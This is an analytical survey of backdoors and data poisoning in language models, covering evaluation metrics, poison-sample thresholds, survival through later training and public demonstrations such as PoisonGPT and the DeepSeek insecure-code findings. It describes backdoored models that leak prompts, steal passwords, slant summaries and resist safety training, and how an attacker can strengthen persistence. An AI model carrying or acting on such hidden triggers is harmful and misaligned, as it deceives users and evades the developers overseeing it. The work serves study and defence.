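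A customer can also ask the finished model to repeat its training questions and check whether it repeats unusually many. When the customer's wording resembled the attacker's, this check recovered 26.7% of the questions, compared with 4.6% from a clean model, which was a clear warning. When the attacker's request was harder to guess, the check recovered only 6.2%, too few to stand out.

### Which permission would stop each route?

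| Route | What the attacker must control | What the attacker can get | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | The base model or its training data, and an account on the finished service | System prompts; up to 76.3% of fine-tuning questions in realistic tests | Allowing only trusted people to query the model |
| Tools | The model, and somewhere to receive what the agent sends | Stored user data, conversations, files and passwords | Allowing the agent to contact only approved addresses |
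| Weights | The base model, and later a copy of the fine-tuned weights | Dozens of training examples | Keeping the fine-tuned weights private |

In the table, the attacker has tampered only with the model. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack hidden instead in program code that comes with a model. The code looks for secrets such as passwords while the customer trains the model, and prepares the model to reveal them later. A customer could prevent this attack by refusing to run the supplied code, but that wouldn't help against altered weights.

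A company that never meant to publish its fine-tuned model loses nothing by keeping the weights private. The other two restrictions have greater drawbacks. A public chatbot has to answer strangers, and a coding agent that can contact only a few approved addresses may not be able to read the documentation or install the software it needs.

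## How is success measured, and what do the numbers hide?

The attack success rates reported so far count different things, such as how often a company's name appears in an answer or how often a request is sent to an attacker's server. These differences are hard to avoid when the output is free text. Wen and colleagues tested their length trigger on classifiers before trying to leak prompts, because a classifier gives an objective measure of success. All the common measures for summaries and conversations miss something.

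### Why word overlap can't catch a lie

Here is a summary of twenty words, all different: "Tarnbeck Lines withdrew two ferries on Tuesday after inspectors found cracks in their hulls, disrupting crossings for thousands of passengers." Suppose a backdoored model replaces "Tarnbeck" with "Brackwater", the name of an invented rival. Nineteen of the twenty words still match the original, so precision and recall are both 0.95, and so is ROUGE-1:

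F = 2 × 0.95 × 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.95) = 0.95

The summary now blames the wrong company, but its ROUGE-1 score is still 0.95. Changing "found" to "discovered" would give the same score and leave the summary true, so no ROUGE-1 cut-off can separate the two. ROUGE-2 scores the false summary higher than the true one. The new name is the first word, so it breaks only one of the 19 word pairs, for a score of 0.95, while "discovered" breaks two, for a score of 0.89.

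Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that neither ROUGE nor the translation score BLEU measures truthfulness. A nearly unchanged ROUGE score is therefore evidence that the attack would be hard to notice, not that the summaries stayed accurate.

### Checking a summary against its source

Some scores compare the summary with the article itself. Many of them test for entailment, meaning that if the article is true, the summary must be true as well. Thota and Nilizadeh use one called AlignScore to look for false facts. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, explain how it works:

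1. The software splits the article into passages of about 350 tokens and the summary into sentences.
2. A model trained on 4.7 million examples rates how well each passage supports each sentence, from 0 to 1.
3. Each sentence keeps its highest rating, and the average of these ratings is the final score.

If a(c, s) is the rating of sentence s against passage c, and the summary has m sentences, then:

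AlignScore = (1/m) × Σ over sentences s of [the largest a(c, s) over all passages c]

Averaging sentence scores helps an attacker who changes only one fact. If four accurate sentences score 0.98 each and a false one scores 0.05, the summary still scores 0.79. The lowest sentence score would be far more informative.

The ratings themselves can also be wrong. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a text about Napoleon's marriage to the Archduchess Marie Louise, a correct sentence about her scores 0.991 and still scores 0.965 when her name is misspelt as "Mari Louze". This doesn't prove that a different person's name would also score highly. In another example, AlignScore gives 0.98 to a sentence that puts a mountain range at "2,000 ft" and 0.02 to one that says "2000 ft". Wang and colleagues trained a replacement partly on altered names and numbers, and it gives the misspelt name 0.44 and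 the number without a comma 0.86.

They also tested how well such scores separate accurate texts from inaccurate ones. They measured the chance that a random accurate text scores higher than a random inaccurate one, so guessing would give 50%. Their most relevant test, SummEdits, uses summaries into which a language model has inserted errors, much as an attacker would. AlignScore reached 80.6% on it and the replacement 84.6%, while checking whether the names in the summary match those in the source reached 56.8%. On a collection of mostly model-written texts, AlignScore reached only 68.5%.

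Another score, MiniCheck, measures whether the source supports each sentence of a summary, as *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026) describes. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025), MiniCheck was one of the two scores that changed least when a model reworded summaries. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that MiniCheck detects false statements, because a score that never changed would do even better on this test and detect no false statements. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) reports signs that superficial cues influence such scores, so adding phrases that state no facts might raise a summary's score.

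Thota and Nilizadeh use AlignScore both to find summaries with false facts in the training data and to decide whether their repair has worked, so their evaluation can hide AlignScore's errors. If AlignScore fails to detect a certain kind of false name, the poisoned summary stays in the data and the model's false output counts as repaired.

### Measuring slant

Researchers usually measure slant with a second model that labels text as positive or negative. Thota and Nilizadeh's classifier also has a neutral label, but they flag a summary only if it turns a positive article negative or a negative one positive. They therefore don't flag a hostile summary of a neutral report on a company's inspection, even though it would satisfy an attacker who wanted to damage the company.

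Their check for demographic bias can also miss bias. It compares how often negative or harmful descriptions appear near each group's name. But one of the attacks they describe gives men leading roles more often, which a summary can do without using negative words.

A sentiment classifier also rates the mood of a text, which may differ from how favorably the text portrays a company. "Tarnbeck Lines moved quickly to comfort the families of the drowned" is sad but flatters the company. "Passengers celebrated the end of Tarnbeck's monopoly" is unflattering to the company, though its mood is cheerful.

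Differential testing removes some of these errors. The tester runs the model on the same article with and without the trigger, for instance by swapping the company's name for a rival's, and compares the two summaries. A sad article is sad in both versions, so its tone no longer distorts the result. But a clean model might also write differently about the two companies because of what it learned about them in training, so the tester needs to run one on the same pairs.

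Reporting the results for each pair of summaries also helps. A rise from 40 to 65 positive summaries in 100 articles could mean that 25 turned positive, or that 35 turned positive and 10 turned negative. The second pattern would suggest a much less reliable backdoor.

### Exact copies and near misses

For leaked prompts, the choice is mainly between overlap and exact match. Overlap can give a high score to a copy that has most of the right words but the wrong meaning, like the false calendar prompt that scored 84 out of 100. Exact match avoids this but counts nearly perfect copies of long prompts as failures. Suppose a model copies each token correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent. It will copy a 50-token prompt perfectly 95% of the time, but a 4,000-token prompt only 2% of the time. The typical copy of the long prompt would have about four wrong tokens, which would hardly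 matter to a rival company. Exact match is the right measure for a stolen password, though, because one wrong character makes it useless.

Exact match can also make a repair look better than it is. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines models with a backdoor that replaces every triggered answer with one fixed refusal. One repair method reduced the attack success rate on Llama 2 by 95%. But many of the remaining answers were refusals in slightly different words, such as "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". The post's author therefore counted good answers instead:

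remaining effect = 1 − (share of good answers after the repair ÷ share expected without the backdoor)

After the repair, 30.47% of the answers to triggered questions were good, compared with an expected 65.63%. By this measure, 53.6% of the backdoor's effect remained.

### Language models as judges

The post's author used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to sort the answers and checked 280 of them by hand. Gemini's labels differed from the author's on 24. After reading Gemini's reasoning, the author decided that Gemini had been wrong on 13 of these and the manual check on 11, which gives Gemini an accuracy of 95.4%. This figure may be slightly too high, because it assumes that both labels were right whenever they matched.

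Even an accurate judge distorts low success rates. If a judge is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, then:

measured rate = 0.95 × true rate + 0.05 × (1 − true rate)

The judge's errors turn a true success rate of 90% into a measured rate of 86%, which does little harm. They also turn a true rate of 1% into 5.9%, so most of the counted successes are the judge's mistakes. This matters most for tests without a trigger, where the true rate should be close to zero.

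Which outputs the judge sees also matters. In *MEGen*, the model-editing study, GPT-4 reviewed only apparent failures. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, searched their agents' output for the attacker's command, then had a model check a sample of the hits. The model judged that 98.5% of the sampled commands would work with one kind of trigger and 93.7% with the other. This is good evidence that the hits were real, but the check couldn't detect successes that the search missed.

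### What would a clean model score?

A clean model that sorts news into four equally common categories will put about 25% of articles in whichever category the attacker has chosen. An attack success rate of 25% on this task therefore means the backdoor has no effect.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) present *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark, or standard set of attacks and tests, that lets researchers compare results. In one test, they edited models' weights so that a trigger would make the models label any news article as sport.

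| Model | Labelled sport without trigger | With trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 27.5% | 98.6% | 71.1 points |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 34.1% | 85.9% | 51.7 points |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 31.7% | 57.0% | 25.3 points |
| Llama 2, with worked examples in the prompt | 48.5% | 55.4% | 6.9 points |

The last attack had a success rate above 50%, but the trigger added only seven percentage points. In another test, the version of Llama 2 in the second row gave the attacker's output less often with the trigger (40.5%) than without it (45.5%).

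The rates without a trigger are also higher than 25%, especially in the last row. The edit may have pushed the model towards sport in general, or the model may have been bad at the task before the edit. Testing an unedited model on the same articles would help distinguish between these explanations.

Summaries also need to be compared with a clean model's. The clean summariser in the model-spinning experiments wrote positive summaries for 41.2% of articles. Clean summarisers also get names and places wrong, so a test of factual substitution has to compare the backdoored model's error rate with a clean model's or count only the particular lie the attacker wanted.

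### What *BackdoorLLM* covers

The benchmark includes eight attacks and seven goals: wrong sentiment labels, sentiment steering, forced refusals, jailbreaking, toxic text, biased text and faulty mathematical reasoning. For most attacks, Li, Huang and colleagues report success rates with and without the trigger. Sentiment steering is the goal closest to the slant discussed earlier. The researchers fine-tuned each model on poisoned instructions and tested it on 200 other instructions.

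| Trigger | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented word | 65.0% | 74.5% | 85.3% | 92.3% |
| A phrase that names OpenAI | 13.8% | 81.7% | 39.0% | 72.7% |
| A phrase that gives the year | 5.1% | 13.2% | 13.1% | 9.3% |
| One of the three, chosen at random | 18.6% | 28.1% | 15.3% | 12.1% |
| All three together | 63.3% | 88.7% | 91.3% | 80.2% |

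Without a trigger, the rates ranged from 0.1% to 6.1%, so the large differences between triggers are real. Li, Huang and colleagues suspect that the year was too ordinary to be a distinctive trigger.

But these figures are weak evidence about subtle slant. Li, Huang and colleagues describe steering as changing the sentiment of a text about a topic, yet in their published samples all five attacks make the model insult the user in nearly the same words. The triggers are also unrelated to the requests. In one sample, the trigger phrase about OpenAI comes before a request to put commas in a sentence. Yan and colleagues' original version of this attack slanted answers about OpenAI itself, which is harder to do and much harder to notice.

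*BackdoorLLM* tests only a crude form of slanted text, and none of its tests changes a fact in a summary or makes a model leak its prompt. The benchmark barely tests false facts at all. Its weight-editing experiments include a set of factual prompts for which the attacker's answer is always the single word "Hungarian", but the results seem to be reported under sentiment steering.

One of its baselines also appears to be wrong. In the comparison of defences, the jailbreaking success rate before any defence averages 96.1%, but all five rates behind this average are identical to those given elsewhere for wrong sentiment labels. The main results give an average of 84.2% for jailbreaking on the same model. After further fine-tuning, one of the defences, the rate was 83.8%, which is no real improvement on 84.2%.

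### One hit in 32 attempts

Some studies count a prompt as a success if any of several attempts works. Hu and colleagues report a rate of 92.7% for their largest agent, with 32 attempts per prompt. If every prompt had the same chance p of success on each attempt, then:

1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927, so p ≈ 0.08

An attack that works 8% of the time could therefore produce the headline figure of 92.7%, but the measured rate per attempt was 50.9%. The 50.9% and 92.7% figures are compatible because some prompts work almost every time and others hardly ever. The 8% figure assumes that every prompt has the same chance of success, which gives the lowest average rate expected to produce 92.7%. The average could be as high as 92.7% if each prompt either always worked or never did.

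The 50.9% figure is the better estimate of what happens when a user makes one request, while the 92.7% figure is more relevant to an attacker who gets many chances at the same prompt. If a study reports only the second kind of figure, the first could lie anywhere in a very wide range.

### What a result should report

To be comparable with others, a result should include:

- **Rates with and without the trigger, for both the poisoned model and a clean one.** These four numbers separate the backdoor's effect from ordinary errors, from damage done by the poisoning and from any effect the trigger has on an honest model.
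- **False activations on a large set of realistic inputs.** Suppose one message in 10,000 contains the trigger and the backdoor activates by mistake on 0.1% of the others. It would then go off by mistake about ten times for every message that contains the trigger, and someone would probably notice.
- **The number of test inputs, attempts and training runs.** For a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 test inputs and 3 points with 1,000. More inputs don't help if training itself is unpredictable. In Hu and colleagues' study, three training runs of a smaller agent with the same amount of poison gave success rates from 24.4% to 83.5%.
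- **A trigger that suits the attack.** If the attack relies on unsuspecting users, the test should use real articles in which the name already appears, at whatever position and length they happen to have. An odd word inserted into a short instruction is a much easier test.
- **Human checks of both apparent successes and apparent failures.** The people checking shouldn't know which model wrote a text or what the automatic judge decided. For a false summary, they need the source article and should check every fact.

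## How much poisoned data does it take, and does the backdoor survive later training?

A high attack success rate is of little use to an attacker who can't get enough poison into the training data, or whose backdoor disappears when the developer trains the model further. Most of the studies described so far report the amount of poison as a share of the training data. If success depends on that share, large models are fairly safe, because even a tiny share of their training data is an enormous amount of text. If it depends instead on the number of poisoned documents, adding clean text gives no protection, and a bigger web scrape gives the attacker more places to post poisoned text.

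### The case for a fixed number

Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger. In the main comparison, each model got about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

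The measure of success was perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 means the text is noticeably damaged. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's training data would have taken 260 million tokens.

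Souly and colleagues found much the same with backdoors that made a model switch from English to German or obey harmful requests. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to switch languages, it took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They fitted a formula to these results, where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

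attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

According to this formula, an attacker facing 100 times as much data needs only about five more poisoned examples. The formula underestimates how many examples the experiments needed to reach the 80% mark, so it is a better guide to the trend than to the exact number. The number also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Raising it by a factor of 16 cut the number needed from 90 to 20.

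The pattern likely arises because clean documents hardly ever contain the trigger, so training on more of them does little to undo the poisoning. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) gives a mathematical account based on a single artificial neuron. If the neuron can't learn new features of its input, the required trigger strength grows in proportion to 1/√share as the poisoned share of the data shrinks. If it can, it becomes a trigger detector, and the required strength grows only with the fourth root of 1/share. Cutting the share by a factor of 10,000 then requires a trigger 10 times as strong instead of 100 times. Because the required strength still depends on the share, this account is better at explaining why tiny shares can work than why a constant number of poisoned documents can.

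### Where the number stops being constant

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, studied three small models that summarise what Java code does. When the code contained an extra line that served as the trigger, the backdoored model replaced its summary with a fixed, harmless-sounding sentence. With 10,000 training examples, poisoning three had no effect, but poisoning nine made the attack succeed more than 80% of the time in almost every test.

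Neither the share nor the number of poisoned examples can explain the results alone. A single poisoned example among 10,000 did nothing, but 20 among 200,000, the same share, planted a working backdoor in two of the three models. With 20 among 300,000, the simplest trigger worked more than 60% of the time on those two models. With 20 among the full 454,451, it worked less than 3% of the time, and the best result for any trigger was 14.1%. The paper's abstract counts this as a success, but the drop suggests that enough clean data can weaken the effect of a very small amount of poisoned data.

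Several other factors affected whether the backdoor took hold:

- **Batch size.** With ten poisoned examples in 10,000, the average success rate was above 80% when the models processed one example per training step and below 5% when they processed 32. A poisoned example has less influence on a step it shares with 31 clean ones. But larger batches also mean fewer steps, and the quality of ordinary summaries fell too, drastically for one model, so the models had also learned less in general.
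- **The trigger's wording.** Rare words and longer triggers worked better. So did a trigger that was identical in every poisoned example, compared with one that varied.
- **Repetition.** Models needed several passes through the data to learn from a few poisoned examples. With five of them, though, one model's success rate fell from over 90% after four passes to about 25% after ten. Wang and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the examples instead of learning the trigger.

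A more complicated behaviour can need far more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested the login-stealing backdoor described earlier across 161 training runs. It never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and did so regularly only from about 1,000. That threshold is about ten times the number needed to make GPT-3.5 switch languages. The results still support the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, since runs just below the threshold failed even when almost half the data was poisoned.

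Near the threshold, the outcome depended largely on chance. Four runs on the same mixture of data had success rates between 23% and 99.7%, although their training errors were almost identical. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored agents began to steal login details even without the trigger, which would make them easy to catch.

### Poisoning an agent from the start

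Hu and colleagues, a team from Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere, tested whether a backdoor planted in pre-training could still make a finished agent run an attacker's command. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% was poison. They then gave the models three kinds of clean post-training:

1. Fine-tuning on examples of general conversation and command-line work.
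2. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the safer of two answers.
3. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well.

The table shows how often the agents produced the attacker's command after all three stages.

| Model size | Ordinary trigger, one attempt | Ordinary trigger, at least one success in 32 attempts | Rare trigger, at least one success in 32 attempts |
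|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Because all three models saw the same amount of clean and poisoned text, the increase must come from their size. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models better retain a rare association through later training. An older study of fine-tuning, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), found a similar trend. With 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion weights made more than twice as many of the errors the attacker wanted as one with 770 million.

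The ordinary trigger, a file path containing a company's name, may have worked better partly because of how the researchers tested it. They put it in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is normal. They put the rare trigger in unrelated tasks, from which they had removed any request to download or install something. An attacker's output may be much easier to plant when it fits the request. If so, a slant would be easier to plant than an abrupt change of subject.

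The form of the poisoned data mattered even more than the trigger. The 92.7% figure came from documents that described the trigger and the command in ordinary prose, while simulated conversations that demonstrated the behaviour gave only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose taught the model something like a fact, which it could use in a new setting, while the conversations taught a response that later training easily replaced.

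With 250 poisoned documents, however, the attack failed at every size. These documents were only about 200 tokens each, so they contained about an eighth as much text as the 250 used by Souly and colleagues. But even with 2,500 documents, roughly the amount of text in the gibberish experiment, the attack barely worked. In the best of these runs, the model produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

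The runs with 50,000 documents and the rare trigger don't show a constant threshold either. After post-training, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, medium and large models. Each rate comes from a single training run, and results varied a great deal between runs. The rates therefore don't disprove a constant threshold, but they do show that the figure of 250 documents can't be applied to every kind of backdoor.

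### Does later training remove it?

The best-known evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude models to write insecure code or a hateful sentence when a trigger, such as a particular year, appeared. According to Souly and colleagues, both backdoors persisted through standard post-training, especially in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples worked best against the backdoors, particularly in smaller models. Huang, Puri and colleagues add in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) that adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better instead of removing the backdoor.

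Other backdoors were much less durable. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes models send a project's stored passwords to an attacker, then trained those models on clean programming tasks. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied poisoning that makes a model favour one brand over its rival without a trigger.

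| Study | Where the poison went in | Behaviour | Later training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Insecure code or a hateful sentence | Safety training | The backdoors persisted, especially in larger models |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights | Pre-training | A fixed command | Fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | 92.0% success after fine-tuning, 92.7% at the end |
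| Souly and colleagues, 6.9 billion weights | Pre-training | A switch to German | Fine-tuning to answer German questions in English | Almost nothing |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Fine-tuning | Answers to harmful requests | Preference training | The trigger no longer had an effect |
| Zhan and colleagues, 3, 7 and 30 billion weights | Before the model's release | Theft of passwords | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Success fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%, then stayed about the same |
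| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion weights | Pre-training | A preference for a brand, no trigger | Fine-tuning | A shift of 19.0 percentage points fell to 2.6 |

Whether a backdoor survives depends partly on whether the later training works against its behaviour. Souly and colleagues trained their model to answer in English, the opposite of what the backdoor did. *Sequential Data Poisoning* and the study by Hu and colleagues took their preference data from the same collection of safer and less safe answers. Preference training on these data deactivated a backdoor that made models answer harmful requests, but hardly affected one that ran a command, probably because nothing in the data discouraged the command. This can't be the whole explanation, because the safety training in *Sleeper Agents* was meant to discourage bad behaviour and still failed to remove the backdoor.

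How much of a backdoor survives also depends on the stage of later training. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model based on the scores its own outputs receive. If the trigger never appears during training, those outputs never include the theft, so there is nothing to penalise.

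Model size does not consistently predict whether a backdoor survives later training. Backdoors lasted better in larger models in *Sleeper Agents* and in Hu and colleagues' study, but the brand preference in Graf and colleagues' study faded more in larger models. Their smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The two pre-training studies cover overlapping model sizes, so the difference probably comes from the behaviour that was implanted. The brand preference had no trigger separating it from ordinary questions, so ordinary fine-tuning may have affected it more.

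An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to survive later training. Zhan and colleagues gave their backdoored models extra training before release, which made the backdoor stronger and less likely to conflict with the developer's later training. In the model with 7 billion weights, this raised the backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning from 20% to 74%, and the rate after reinforcement learning was 76%. Tests of ordinary backdoors may therefore underestimate how well a determined attacker's backdoor would survive.

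### When later training strengthens a slant

Clean reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor that initially has almost no effect. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026), two models sent users' questions to an attacker's server at most 0.2% of the time after poisoned fine-tuning. The server returned correct answers, so attempts that used it earned higher scores, and reinforcement learning made them more common. The rate rose to between 40% and 98% on the training tasks and between 13% and 30% on unfamiliar questions. When only 2% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, the backdoor was too weak for this to happen.

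The attacker could then use the server to slant the model. Lai and colleagues had the server add a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer to its correct answers and ask the model to copy it. They tested Qwen3, an open model with 8 billion weights, on 103 new questions about printers. During training, the share of its answers that mentioned the brand rose from 7% to 68%, while the share for the brand it had favoured before fell from 64% to 21%. The model recommended the new brand even when it didn't contact the server, so the preference had become part of its weights.

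The same attack failed on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which identified the recommendation as advertising and refused to copy it. The model still sent questions to the server. The attack requires the developer to let the model contact outside addresses during training, so blocking unknown addresses would stop it.

### What this means for slants, false facts and leaks

Gibberish is unusually easy to plant because any nonsense counts as a success. A fixed command is harder, but the model still has only one string to learn. Hu and colleagues say it is an open question whether behaviour that can't be reduced to a memorised string would survive later training equally well.

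An attacker who can reach the fine-tuning data may need only a few poisoned examples to slant a model's text. Virtual prompt injection still worked well with 52, close to the number needed to make GPT-3.5 switch languages. But that experiment didn't vary the amount of clean data, so it can't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data mattered. Slants seem to fade under later training. The spun news summariser lost most of its slant after further training on clean news, and the brand preference faded in much the same way.

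To leak prompts, a model has to learn only a general copying rule, as tests by Wen and colleagues showed. Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models repeat their prompts, and it survived post-training. But they poisoned 0.1% of the training data, so the figure of 250 documents can't be applied to leaks.

Poisoned text designed to cause leaks may also be less likely to reach the training data. Some developers use a language model to rewrite scraped text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the poison for gibberish and prompt-repeating attacks but kept about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims. A claim that one brand is safer than another still makes sense after rewriting, but a demonstration of strange behaviour may not.

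Graf and colleagues also estimated how many web pages an attacker would have to target. They found that 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 71.9% of comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the developer's filters. Multiplying these gives a 0.13% chance that a comment aimed at a random page reaches the training data, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents. Automated software could do this, but the experiments with agents suggest that a more demanding backdoor would need many times more.

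Training a model to falsify one fact in an otherwise accurate summary probably takes more poisoned data than training it to give any of these fixed responses, though none of these studies measured how much. The backdoor in the code summarisers is the closest in subject, but it replaced each summary entirely with the same sentence.

These limits matter less to a malicious model builder, who can poison all of the training data, as *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. But the backdoor still has to survive whatever training the victim does after downloading the model.

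## Have such backdoors been used, and how much harm would they do?

Researchers built every backdoor described so far. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports "no public evidence" as of July 2026 that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. The closest incidents are demonstrations, or odd behaviour that nobody has traced to an attacker. None is a confirmed case of a criminal, company or government using a backdoor to falsify summaries, slant text or leak private prompts.

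Semgrep's statement that there are no known cases is more credible because the company sells security software and would have more to gain from announcing attacks. But the lack of known cases is still weak evidence that backdoors haven't been used, since, as Semgrep also points out, nobody has a reliable way to find one in a model. A stolen password may eventually lead to a suspicious login, but someone who reads a slanted summary about a ferry company has no reason to complain.

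Attackers hide malware in model files. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes such exploits as fairly common, because machine-learning researchers have often used insecure file formats. But this malware attacks the computer that loads the file and doesn't change what the model writes. A count of "malicious models" on a download site may therefore include no backdoors of the kind covered here.

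### PoisonGPT

The demonstration most like a real attack came in 2023, when the company Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Huynh and Hardouin explain in *PoisonGPT* that they changed this one fact by model editing, the technique *MEGen* also uses. They then put the model on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, under the name "EleuterAI", a misspelling of EleutherAI, the group that made the original.

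According to the AI Incident Database, the download page had a warning that this wasn't the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but no mention that the model would give false information. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril publicly admitted what it had done. Huynh and Hardouin don't report that anyone was deceived, and they concede that the false name is easy to defend against. Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload models to Hugging Face under the real name, so the false one works only if a user overlooks the missing letter.

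Huynh and Hardouin's evidence that standard tests would miss the edit is weak. On the ToxiGen benchmark, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%. But ToxiGen is about toxic language, so a model could get every question about the moon wrong without lowering its score. A test of general knowledge, with some questions about Neil Armstrong, would have been more informative. They also use the article to promote AICert, a Mithril product meant to prove which data and code produced a model.

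### Backdoors for under $100

More recent demonstrations mostly show that backdoors have become cheap. Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, reports that a security researcher poisoned an open model in about an hour for less than $100. ThreatCluster's *Low cost data poisoning attacks compromise open weight AI* identifies the researcher as Katie Paxton-Fear and says she used ten poisoned training examples. The backdoor allowed remote code execution, the same danger that Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft warned about, so the experiment provides little evidence about false or slanted summaries.

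ProjectDiscovery's password-stealing model cost less than $50. By November 2026 the price had fallen below $30, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly*. A team from two American universities told two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, what backdoor they wanted, and the models worked out which weights to change. The edits changed as little as 0.0003% of a target model's weights and required no training. The five target models moderate content or read text in images, so this isn't evidence about summaries either. But it suggests that an attacker may soon need very little expertise.

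Goldberg's demonstration in *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* is closer to everyday office use, because an unsuspecting employee could easily trigger the backdoor with an ordinary request for a summary.

In October 2026, the security company Pillar Security announced a backdoor called BadEngram. It is another demonstration, although the headline of the Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026) might suggest that the company had caught an attacker. The article began as an AI draft of Pillar's own announcement, so it adds little independent evidence.

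Several of these demonstrations come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, which gives them a reason to advertise the lowest price and the most alarming outcome, though it doesn't make the results wrong. The prices cover only making the backdoor. An attacker must also persuade people to use the model, which may be far more expensive. Huynh and Hardouin imagine a government or large organisation paying to build a poisoned model good enough to top Hugging Face's rankings.

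### DeepSeek's insecure code

Even when a widely used model behaves as if it had a trigger, it can be very hard to tell whether anyone intended this. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) examines DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model with 671 billion weights. CrowdStrike, which sells security products, gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied the system prompt to say who the code was for, such as a bank in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. The model did each task five times with each of the 121 variations.

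This was a form of differential testing. The share of answers containing vulnerable code was 19% when the prompt mentioned no customer and 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is an increase of 43%, or about eight more vulnerable answers in every 100, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%. The Tibet figure comes from only 250 answers and appears to be the largest of many comparisons, so chance probably exaggerates it somewhat. CrowdStrike used a language model to rate the code, and the model's ratings were 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person had also rated.

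The pattern is probably real, since CrowdStrike found significant effects for several politically sensitive subjects, and similar or stronger effects in a smaller version of the model. In a follow-up, the model repeatedly built a website for a Uyghur group without working login checks, leaving private user data open to anyone. Its websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

CrowdStrike doesn't claim to know the cause and thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training for this may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things in general, which could then have affected the code it wrote. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on one narrow behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated tasks.

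The size of the effect also fits an accident better than an attack. Planted backdoors often work more than 90% of the time, but just over a quarter of the answers for the Tibetan control system had such a flaw. This doesn't rule out intent, because an attacker might prefer a weak effect that is easier to deny. The model's refusals look more deliberate. It refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after working out a detailed plan. CrowdStrike ran the model without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

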